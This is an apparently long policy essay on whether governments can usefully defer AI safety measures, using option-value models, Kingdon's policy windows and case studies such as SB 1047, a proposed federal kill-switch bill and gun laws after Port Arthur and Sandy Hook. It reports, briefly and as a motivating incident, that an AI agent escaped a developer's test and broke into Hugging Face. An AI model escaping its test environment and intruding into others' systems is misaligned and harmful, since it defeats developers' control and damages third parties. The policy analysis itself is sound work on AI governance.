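# Whether Postponed AI Safety Measures Can Still Be Adopted Well After a Crisis

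## What deferring an AI safety measure assumes

A government defers an AI safety measure when it waits to enact the measure until it knows more about the threat it addresses. For example, a rule could require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to keep a working means of shutting their models down. A legislature could pass that rule now, or wait until it knows whether the rule is needed, which models it should cover, and what "shutting down" should mean for software that runs in several data centres at once.

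California faced this choice in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on large AI models. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would have required developers to build the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" before training a model, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, because he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wanted a framework based on evidence about where AI systems were heading.

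The veto left lawmakers free to pass a better version later, and in July 2026 two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, tried to do so. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) had got out of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

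### The option and its exercise

A government that postpones an AI safety measure hopes it is holding what economists call a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to take an action later. A firm that buys the empty plot beside its factory has one. It can build next year if orders rise, and if they fall, it has lost no more than it paid for the plot. The option has value because new information may arrive before the firm has to decide. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025) applies the idea to regulators, who can act at once or hold their authority "in reserve" until they understand the problem better.

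The firm exercises, or uses, its option by building. A government does so by enacting the postponed measure, or by activating it if the law already provides for it. The comparison is weakest here, because the firm's board can vote at its next meeting to build on land the firm already owns. A government that has put off a statute often has no authority in reserve and can only ask for it from a legislature with hundreds of members, a set calendar and other business. A postponed measure's exercisability is the likelihood that a government could adopt it in time and in usable form once it was needed. Anyone who defends waiting on the ground that it keeps the option open assumes that exercisability is reasonably high.

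The case for waiting also depends on the kind of measure. It is better for tailored measures, which target one specific AI threat, than for broad ones, which help against many, because the more closely a rule fits one threat, the more its design depends on facts that nobody has yet. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, names whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates as steps that governments can take now with little harm to innovation. These are broad measures, because a regulator can use the information whatever the danger turns out to be. A shutdown requirement is more tailored. It helps when a system is misbehaving on computers that its developer controls, but it does little about a person who already has a harmful answer from a chatbot and acts on it at home. A single bill can include both kinds of measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, for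 example, combines a shutdown duty with a duty to report incidents within 15 days.

### What has to go right after the wait

If the government waits and the threat turns out to be real, the option to adopt the measure later will have been worth keeping only if all of the following are true at that point.

1. Someone notices the threat in time. This may get harder as models improve. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for audits of frontier developers, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their reasons for acting are harder to understand.

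2. Political will appears, and it appears among people who can pass a law. Public alarm is not enough. In the November 2026 midterm elections more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report, yet they also find it unclear what shape any action in Congress will take. President Donald Trump, who can veto what Congress passes, had called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" in September.

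3. A usable text exists. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website bears a stamp of 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had words on paper when attention came. The words may not fit the event, however. The bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), and the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model that the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast lists it as an open question whether the bill would reach such a case. A text that someone drafts before the event is partly a guess about the event.

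4. Lawmakers understand the text. The phrase "kill switch" suggests a single button, but the federal bill lists separate powers to stop a model from producing output, to cut off users, to suspend particular accounts and to shut the whole system down. Its reach also differs from California's. SB 1047 would have bound developers before training started. The federal bill binds companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A member who favours "a kill switch" could be favouring either. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

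5. The measure passes without serious distortion. Distortion is the gap between the measure that a crisis produces and the one that careful design would have produced. The gap can lie in the target (the wrong systems or companies), in breadth (too many or too few of them) or in duration.

6. Agencies and companies can carry it out. The federal bill gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, and the department would then need people able to check, by audit or inspection, that a company had really obeyed an order. Some measures also slip out of physical reach during the wait. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people's copies go on running whatever the developer switches off.

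7. The measure lasts as long as the threat does. A later legislature can repeal it and a court can strike it down. It may also lapse under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Five of the conditions are political: political will, a usable text, lawmakers' understanding, passage without distortion, and the law's survival. Noticing the threat depends mainly on monitoring and technical skill, and carrying out the measure is mainly administrative. Both also depend on politics, because a legislature decides whether companies must report incidents and how much an agency can spend. Arguments for waiting rely heavily on knowledge; Rinehart, for example, holds that detection matters more than prevention against existential risks. But a government can detect a threat and still be unable to pass a law.

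The seven conditions may also be unlikely to all hold, even if each one is likely to. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all seven would hold slightly less than half the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real probabilities and a condition can hold partly.

Some of the conditions also conflict, because a shock that creates the missing political will can leave legislators with a poorer understanding of a measure and a worse design. Political will often follows a focusing event, a sudden, rare and visibly harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Such an event may open what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, so that major change can pass. Legislatures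 usually shorten their procedures to pass crisis legislation, which is law enacted during or soon after a shock. This helps a bill pass before the will fades, but it cuts into the hearings and redrafting in which members learn what the bill does and can improve it.

### No action, late action and action of the wrong kind

The option fails most plainly if the threat arrives and the legislature passes nothing, which can happen without organised opposition. In mid-September 2026, several rival AI bills were in circulation and the House had one week of work left before a break that would run until after the midterms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson was saying that AI legislation can't be rushed. Four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the shutdown bill had not left committee. It would be premature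 to call that a failure, because inaction is hard to distinguish from slowness while it is happening. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends in January 2027. AP expects Democrats to have a new opening when they take control of the next Congress, but it also expects them to struggle because Congress legislates slowly and the president dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

Action can also come too late. If Congress had passed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the day it was introduced, the department's first rules would have been due on 21 October. Whether three months is too long depends on the harm. A law that comes a year after the first warning may be early enough for a danger that builds up over years. But an agent that breaks into other companies' computers does its damage in days, so a rule helps only if it is already in force.

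The government may also act quickly and do the wrong thing, as it did in June 2026. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, recounts that on 10 June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of the need to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" for risks that would compound quickly. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to forbid Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and that Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that an order designed to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting the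 people who defend against them.

The episode is only partly evidence against waiting. The government found a power it could use within days and without a new statute, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible even while the facts remained unclear. But the government lacked a proportionate power. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act draw the same lesson. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, they object that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" and propose a graduated set of responses instead. The wrong measure can be worse than none if it disables useful systems and leaves the threat in place.

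### Premature rules and rules made in a crisis

People who favor waiting fear that a legislature will lock in the wrong rule before it understands the technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes this case against the shutdown bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects officials to misuse the shutdown power more often than they use it to stop an intrusion, and companies to treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety" when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The magazine adds that critics see the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The stamp on the draft is evidence against that description, but Thierer's objections would apply even to a shutdown power that Congress had debated for years.

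Opponents of deferral fear that lawmakers will end up writing the rules during an emergency. Wiener, promoting SB 1047, complained of a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and then lamenting it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." In Lieu and Moran's press release, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking up the matter "before a crisis forces the question".

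These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they can be true of different measures. A duty to report serious incidents would look much the same whether Congress wrote it in 2024 or in 2028, so Congress would learn little about its design by waiting, and would expose it to every political condition on the list. Congress might learn more by waiting to decide which models need a shutdown capability. Newsom doubted in 2024 that size and cost were the right test. The 2026 federal bill still uses a test of that kind, $100 million worth of computing, though it requires the department to revise its definitions every year. If two or three more years of evidence would produce a much better test, there is a real case for delay, provided that Congress can still pass the better rule then. Much of the disagreement over timing is about how much a government would learn by waiting and how likely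 it is to be able to use what it learned, and both have to be estimated separately for each measure.

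## The value of waiting when later action may fail

The idea that waiting has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that an owner could develop but never restore. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the land wild, but they will learn more over time. If the owner waits, she can use what she learns to decide whether to develop it. Leaving the land wild is therefore worth more than a calculation that ignores future learning would suggest, even to an owner who does not mind risk. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974.

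Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms usually cannot recover what they invest but can often delay investing. In one of the book's examples, a firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the firm loses a year's sale, because it avoids building a factory whose widgets sell for $100.

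The $773 depends on the firm being able to build next year. If there were a 30 percent chance that the town would refuse permission by then, waiting would be worth only $541, and the firm would do better to build now.

The theory also does not settle whether companies or regulators should hold back, because regulating and failing to regulate can both have irreversible effects, and an argument from option value has to count both. Arrow and Fisher treated development as the irreversible step, so their argument favoured "some restriction of the activity". But companies also cannot recover what they spend on complying with a regulation. Lawryshyn and Pickard (2023) recount in *Real Options in Environmental Policy* that Pindyck identified both problems in environmental policy in 2000, the unrecoverable cost of acting and the permanent damage that can result from not acting. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty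 in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) likewise compares the sunk costs of a regulation with the "sunk benefits" of the damage it avoids.

### Rinehart's case for not passing AI bills

In a February 2025 essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Will Rinehart argues that a widening gap between fast technology and slow law can be a reason to wait, though many people want to close it quickly. He thinks that writing new rules for every innovation risks writing the wrong ones. His argument is plausible for tailored measures, but it does not show that the mistakes in an early rule would do more harm than having no rule in the meantime.

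Rinehart then draws on the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who argue that a firm considering a new technology is always choosing between adopting it now and deciding later, not between adopting and not adopting. He says the same of regulation, and adds that waiting lets regulators see where problems arise. That is likely for common harms, such as those from biased hiring software, because they lead to complaints. It is less certain for a rare and severe harm, where the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself.

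Rinehart's case for treating waiting as an option depends on the premise that authority is held "in reserve". From this he concludes that the assessment of any new regulation should include the value of keeping future flexibility. But his essay is about bills, and if a bill is rejected, the agency gets no new powers to hold in reserve. Taken literally, the premise supports passing a law that gives an agency discretion and then letting the agency wait.

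*Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a comment from the Center for Growth and Opportunity on draft federal guidance of 2023, applies to regulation the three conditions that Dixit and Pindyck set for an option: the decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and the decision-maker has some leeway over timing. Governments can postpone a decision, but they may not be able to act when they later want to. Management scholars have raised this problem for firms. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later on. An unpassed bill meets these tests poorly, because nobody has a right to its passage and, if the threat is catastrophic, the loss from waiting has no obvious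 bound.

### A two-period model

A simple model shows how much depends on this premise. In the first period, a government has a measure ready and either enacts it or waits. The threat is real with probability q, and the government finds out whether it is real before the second period. A perfect measure costs C and brings a benefit of B if the threat is real and the measure is in force in time.

A government that acts now pays C whatever happens. It secures only a share g of the benefit, because an early design may aim at the wrong systems:

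Value of acting now = q·g·B − C

A government that waits pays nothing unless the threat proves real. If it does, the legislature enacts the measure with probability p, and the resulting law secures a share f of the benefit, after losses from delay and distortion:

Value of waiting = q·p·(f·B − C)

Between them, p and f make up the measure's exercisability. Rinehart's premise amounts to setting both at or near 1.

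Suppose a threat has a 20 percent chance of materialising (q = 0.2), and a measure against it costs 10 (C = 10) and brings a benefit of 100 if the threat materialises (B = 100). These numbers are illustrative and not based on data. If the early design is perfect (g = 1), acting now is worth 10. Waiting is worth 18 if later action is certain and perfect (p = f = 1), because the government avoids the cost in the 80 percent of cases where the threat never materialises. If later action would be perfect but is not certain, waiting is better only if p, the probability that the government acts once the threat materialises, is above 0.56. If delay and distortion also destroy 30 percent of the benefit (f = 0.7), p has to be above 0.83.

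A flawed early design makes waiting more attractive. The table gives the value of acting now and the lowest p at which waiting is as good as acting now.

| Share of benefit from early design (g) | Value of acting now | Break-even p if f = 1 | Break-even p if f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who agree about the threat may still disagree about waiting, because they differ on how much a measure would improve with time. Someone who expects a shutdown law passed in 2026 to miss 40 percent of what matters should wait even if Congress is quite unlikely to act later. But someone who thinks an incident-reporting duty would be nearly as good now as in two years should wait only if they are much more confident that Congress will act.

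The size of the danger also matters, though in the usual theory it often does not. Lawryshyn and Pickard give a textbook version of the choice in which a government that waits can always implement the policy later if it turns out to be worthwhile. The large payoff in the good case then doesn't affect the comparison, because the government collects it either way. It does affect the comparison when later action can fail. If B is 1,000 instead of 100 and g = 1, acting now is worth 190, and waiting is better only if p is above 0.96. With f = 0.7, waiting is worse even if enactment is certain. When B is so large that the cost hardly matters, waiting is better only if p times f is greater than g. The case for waiting on a possible catastrophe then depends on the early design being very poor, because avoiding the cost of an unneeded law is worth little by comparison.

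A likelier threat also raises the break-even p, which strengthens the case for acting now. At q = 0.5, with B back at 100, the break-even p is 0.89 even without distortion (g = 1). At q = 0.1, acting now has zero net expected value, so waiting is better at any p above zero if the later law is worth its cost.

The model favours early action in one respect, because it assumes that the government can enact the measure today. Newsom could do so when SB 1047 was on his desk, but a member of Congress whose bill is stuck in committee cannot. But the model also leaves out the chance to amend an early law, which makes acting now more valuable because a government could improve a poor design later. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, recommend that policymakers err on the side of caution and treat AI regulation as an investment that they can later expand, revise or abandon. However, amendment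 also requires a later legislature to act, and it may fail to amend a law just as it may fail to pass one.

### False alarms and worse shocks

So far, we have assumed that waiting does no harm if the threat is not real. In practice, a legislature that has waited may respond to a false alarm by passing a needless law. Let a be the probability that it does so when there is no real threat, and K the cost of that law. The value of waiting then falls by (1 − q)·a·K. In the example with g = 1, if a = 0.1 and the needless law costs the same 10 as a careful one, the break-even p rises from 0.56 to 0.60, or from 0.83 to 0.90 when f = 0.7. If haste makes the law broader and raises its cost to 30, the break-even values are 0.69 and slightly more than 1, so waiting is never the better choice when f = 0.7. Only needless laws that an earlier measure would have prevented should count towards a, since a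 legislature can also overreact to a false alarm when it already has a law in place.

A needless law costs more the longer it lasts. CGO argues that governments rarely reverse regulations. It cites the consultancy Deloitte's estimate that agencies have never updated 67.4 percent of US regulations, and it points to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which Congress extended several times past its original expiry date of 2005. Deloitte's figure is weak evidence that bad rules survive, because a rule may go unchanged when it works well. CGO therefore urges care before regulating. A mistaken early law would keep costing money, but so would a mistaken law passed after a false alarm, and the PATRIOT Act was itself written in a crisis.

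Estimating p and f separately and multiplying them can also mislead, because a worse shock may raise p and lower f. Suppose that mild and severe shocks are equally likely. After a mild shock, the legislature acts 40 percent of the time and its law secures 90 percent of the benefit. After a severe one, it acts 90 percent of the time, but its law secures only 50 percent. The averages are 0.65 for p and 0.7 for f, which would make waiting worth 7.8. Calculating each case separately gives 6.8, because most of the laws that pass follow severe shocks and secure less of the benefit. The relevant f is the average share of the benefit secured by the laws that pass, about 0.62 in this example.

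The correlation could run the other way. After a severe shock, a legislature might pass a bill in a week that would otherwise have taken a year, and if a good draft already existed, f could rise along with p. A model also cannot show how often shocks open a policy window, which requires evidence from past events.

### A different government will hold the option

A firm that buys an option decides for itself later whether to use it, and it will probably still want profit. A government that postpones a measure cannot promise to adopt it later, because the decision passes to whoever holds office when the threat appears. Those officials may think the benefit smaller or the cost larger, or depend on different supporters. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 in 2024, but he cannot guarantee that a later governor will be offered a better bill or will sign it. The handover does not always make later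 adoption less likely, since a new government may be keener to act than the old one.

Waiting may also change who has influence. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, in which an industry's standing grows with its market. If so, p falls over time, even if the evidence of danger gets stronger. The present government can try to offset this by spending money to make later action easier and better, which *Radical Optionality* calls preparing to regulate.

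Economists study a related problem, time-consistency, which is whether a policymaker will still want to carry out a plan when the time comes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a regulator that caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns more. They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company's private information and appetite for risk. It is also the only rule of that kind that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The proof allows for the regulator's incentives to change over time, but the model assumes that its values stay the same and that it can always impose the cap, which leaves out the possibility that an election upsets the plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge this limitation when they write that "perhaps policy action will not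 materialize even if warranted."

### What economic models assume about later enforcement

Other formal work on the timing of AI regulation reaches different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, but it shares the assumption that a regulator can carry out its later decision. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster, so the best path is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. It may even be best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because the potential damage grows with its capabilities. If disaster strikes, each sector that uses the technology has some chance of being stuck with it. In the main version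 of the model, the planner immediately switches all the sectors that are not stuck back to the old technology. This version therefore allows for harm that continues because a sector cannot give up the technology, but not for a government that fails to withdraw it where it could.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that it arrives through use, and reaches very different conclusions. If adoption is reversible, it can be worth adopting quickly, learning about the harm and pulling back, even when the planner expects a loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should be more careful, while a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little to learn.

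When adoption is reversible, the argument for adopting AI in full depends on the government actually withdrawing it if it proves dangerous. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is dangerous, damage of 4, that the chance of danger is 30 percent, and that the second period counts for 90 percent of the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second, because the planner continues only if the technology is safe. The total is 0.43. But if the government sometimes failed to withdraw a dangerous technology, each failure would bring a net loss of 3 in the second period, and the expected total would be negative once the chance of withdrawal fell below about 47 percent. The chance of failed withdrawal is an addition to Gans's model, in which a single planner withdraws the technology whenever it learns of harm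 and can do so. Gans argues that harms seen in real use motivate "a strong ex post regulatory response". He also discusses institutions that would help policymakers react faster and treats investment in them as a form of insurance, so he does not take good reactions entirely for granted.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose whether to release an algorithm or test it in a sandbox (a controlled trial), then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The plan works only if the regulator can enforce a withdrawal.

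In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the regulator commits to a rule at the start, before it knows how much protection safety research provides. The rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and limits how far development may fall behind schedule. In Gan's main scenario, a lab has 30 months in all and would need at least 17.2 of them to bring its final model under the cap, even if it put all its computing power into safety research. A late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap, which is a reason to expect f to fall with delay, however good the later law is. Gan's model has no legislature that might weaken or repeal the rule before the 30 months are up.

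Papers about the best speed of adoption can reasonably leave out political failure for simplicity. That omission is a serious problem when someone uses their results to argue that a legislature can safely wait.

### The reply that existing law already covers much

Rinehart disputes the charge that waiting leaves governments powerless. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. He also lists discrimination cases, consumer protection law, product recall authority and an open Federal Trade Commission investigation. In his view, a new statute is only one way to govern, and often the least efficient one in a fast-moving industry.

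This argument is better than the claim about reserved authority, because agencies and courts can use these powers without waiting for a new law. If existing law would already secure 40 of the 100 units of benefit, a new measure can add at most 60. With a perfect early design, acting now is then worth only 2, and the break-even p falls from 0.56 to 0.20, or from 0.83 to 0.31 when f = 0.7. So a legislature could still be right to wait even if it is fairly unlikely to act later.

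The reply holds only to the extent that existing powers fit the threat, and counting documents does not show whether they do. Consumer protection and recall powers are better suited to a faulty product on sale than to an unreleased model that breaks out of its developer's test, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Even a power that reaches the right company may be too blunt. For example, the export order of June 2026 against Anthropic had a high p but a low f in the model's terms.

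## How a shock opens a political window, and how it closes

In the model above, p is the probability that a government adopts a postponed measure once the threat turns out to be real. Political scientists have not estimated p, but they have studied for four decades why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. Much of that work builds on the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

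### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that develop mostly independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that officials learn about problems from indicators such as accident statistics, from feedback on existing programmes and from focusing events. Indicators and feedback often fail to get officials' attention, and Kingdon thought that most problems needed "a little push".

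The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may work on for years with no prospect of a vote. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for the world to build the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development, for use if and when there is the political will.

The politics stream covers which party holds power, what interest groups want, and the national mood. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the public's preferences as elected officials perceive them, which may differ from what opinion polls show.

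A policy window is a chance to join, or couple, the three streams. A policy entrepreneur usually does this. This is a person or group that develops a proposal in advance and promotes it when a problem gets attention and politicians have a reason to act. Lieu and Moran tried to couple the streams with the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face breach. The proposal usually has to exist before the window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to develop options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone can use them.

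Some windows open predictably, such as when a new government takes office, and others open with a disaster. According to a summary of Kingdon from the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window can close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people decide that nothing will come of the effort, or no single proposal emerges. A window also closes when the problem seems to have been fixed, so an AI company could close one by promising better safeguards after an accident, whether or not they work.

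Kingdon explained how an issue gets onto the agenda, which happens before a law is passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis also describe the window as a chance to set the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy as adopted only when officials have chosen it over its competitors and formally enacted it. So p combines at least two probabilities. Suppose a shock has a 60 percent chance of putting a measure on the agenda, and a measure on the agenda has a 40 percent chance of passing. Then p is 0.24, below four of the six break-even values in the earlier table.

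### Which disasters get attention

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland proposed a stricter definition, under which a potential focusing event must be sudden and rare, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. It must also do harm, or reveal possible harm, that is or could be concentrated in one place or community. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

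*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that they led to different kinds of politics. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised.

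Focusing events also mobilize opponents of change. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of these events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, but that interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. According to DeLeo and colleagues, later research suggests that political windows tend to open as experience of similar events accumulates, rather than after a single event. If that is true of AI, a government that defers a measure may go through several incidents before it acts.

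### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave an early account of how windows close, though he wrote before Kingdon and did not use the term. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually far worse at this stage than they are later, when the public takes an interest.
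2. A dramatic series of events leads to alarmed discovery, along with enthusiasm for solving the problem.
3. People realise what significant progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. In the post-problem stage, other issues take over, and this one gets only what Downs called "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

The third stage is the most difficult for a deferred AI measure. A rule that would delay a popular product has visible drawbacks, and its opponents have a strong incentive to publicise them once the rule is under consideration. Agencies also have little time to act. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of Downs's idea, found that government organisations were most active during the peak of public concern or immediately after it.

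However, Downs's cycle can make public attention seem more futile than it is. DeLeo and colleagues note Birkland's view that an event can change institutions for the long term even though interest in it fades. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass and remained in force long after most people had stopped thinking about the Exxon Valdez. If a law can stay in force without fresh political support, attention has to last only until the law passes.

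### Port Arthur and Sandy Hook

DeLeo and colleagues observe that US school shootings attract attention but do not often change policy. A comparison with Australia helps show why.

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory police ministers agreed on a National Firearms Agreement. It barred most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic or pump-action shotguns, and required owners to register every gun and show a genuine reason for having it. The federal government paid for a buyback that took in roughly 650,000 guns. Because the states control most gun law in Australia, each state and territory had to put the new rules into effect separately, and all had done so by 1998.

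On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The US Senate voted on gun control four months later, on 17 April 2013. A proposal to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online received 54 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed to advance. A ban on assault weapons lost by 40 to 60, and a limit on magazine size lost by 46 to 54. The House of Representatives did not vote on any of them.

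Both countries had a problem that nobody could overlook, and both had proposals ready. An Australian committee on violence had recommended stricter national gun controls in 1990, and the American assault weapons bill built on a federal ban in force from 1994 to 2004. They differed in the politics stream. Prime Minister John Howard had won a large majority eight weeks before Port Arthur, the Labor opposition supported him, and the leaders of his rural coalition partner backed the agreement despite anger among their own voters. In Washington, Republicans controlled the House, and a minority of senators could block a bill. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks, but the measure didn't have enough votes in Congress.

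This explanation is a little too easy, because anyone can say after a failed vote that the politics stream was missing. The two countries also differ in their constitutions, their gun lobbies and the number of guns people own. American state legislatures provide a better test, because they were all responding to the same shock. New York enacted a strict gun law on 15 January 2013, a month after Sandy Hook. Connecticut followed on 4 April, after votes of 26 to 10 in its Senate and 105 to 44 in its House, both of which Democrats controlled. The shooting took place in Connecticut, which may help explain that state's law but not New York's. These results suggest that who held power mattered a great deal.

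Congress eventually passed a gun law in June 2022, after shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate vote was 65 to 33. This fits the finding that experience has to accumulate, but the law was much narrower than the proposals made more than nine years earlier, in 2013. It contained neither an assault weapons ban nor background checks on all sales.

### The shocks that produced no law

Estimating p from famous crisis laws such as the PATRIOT Act gives too high a figure, because the sample contains only the shocks after which a legislature acted. Suppose 50 similar shocks lead to 10 laws, so that p is 0.2. A researcher who starts with the 10 laws will find a shock before each one but miss the other 40 shocks. Those laws can still help her estimate f, the share of the benefit that a late law secures, but not p.

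In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper on AI crises, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose these cases for their different levels of global impact, the interdependence of their outcomes and the diversity of the responses to them. Comparing them is a sensible way to learn what distinguishes a good response from a bad one. But governments responded on a large scale in all three cases, so the comparison is little help in judging how often a crisis fails to prompt such a response. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that not every crisis changes governance.

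Birkland's definition offers a way to avoid the problem, because a researcher can use it to list potential focusing events before looking at how governments responded. DeLeo and colleagues took a similar approach to COVID-19, treating it as one of several outbreaks since 1995, including SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza. They counted how often the diseases were mentioned in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. These counts measure attention, so a researcher would still have to find out which outbreaks led to laws.

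A count that stops too soon can also make p look too low. Congress had passed neither an oil spill law four months after the Exxon Valdez spill nor a gun law four months after Sandy Hook. Someone counting at that point would have recorded two failures, although Congress later passed the oil spill law. AI has had too few severe shocks to calculate a rate at all, so the best available estimate has to come from other fields, with some adjustment for who holds power at the time.

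### Which AI harms would open a window

A 2026 conference panel in Dublin discussed which AI shocks might move regulators, focusing on cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo, who introduced the discussion, thought that the biggest event does not always drive new rules, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter.

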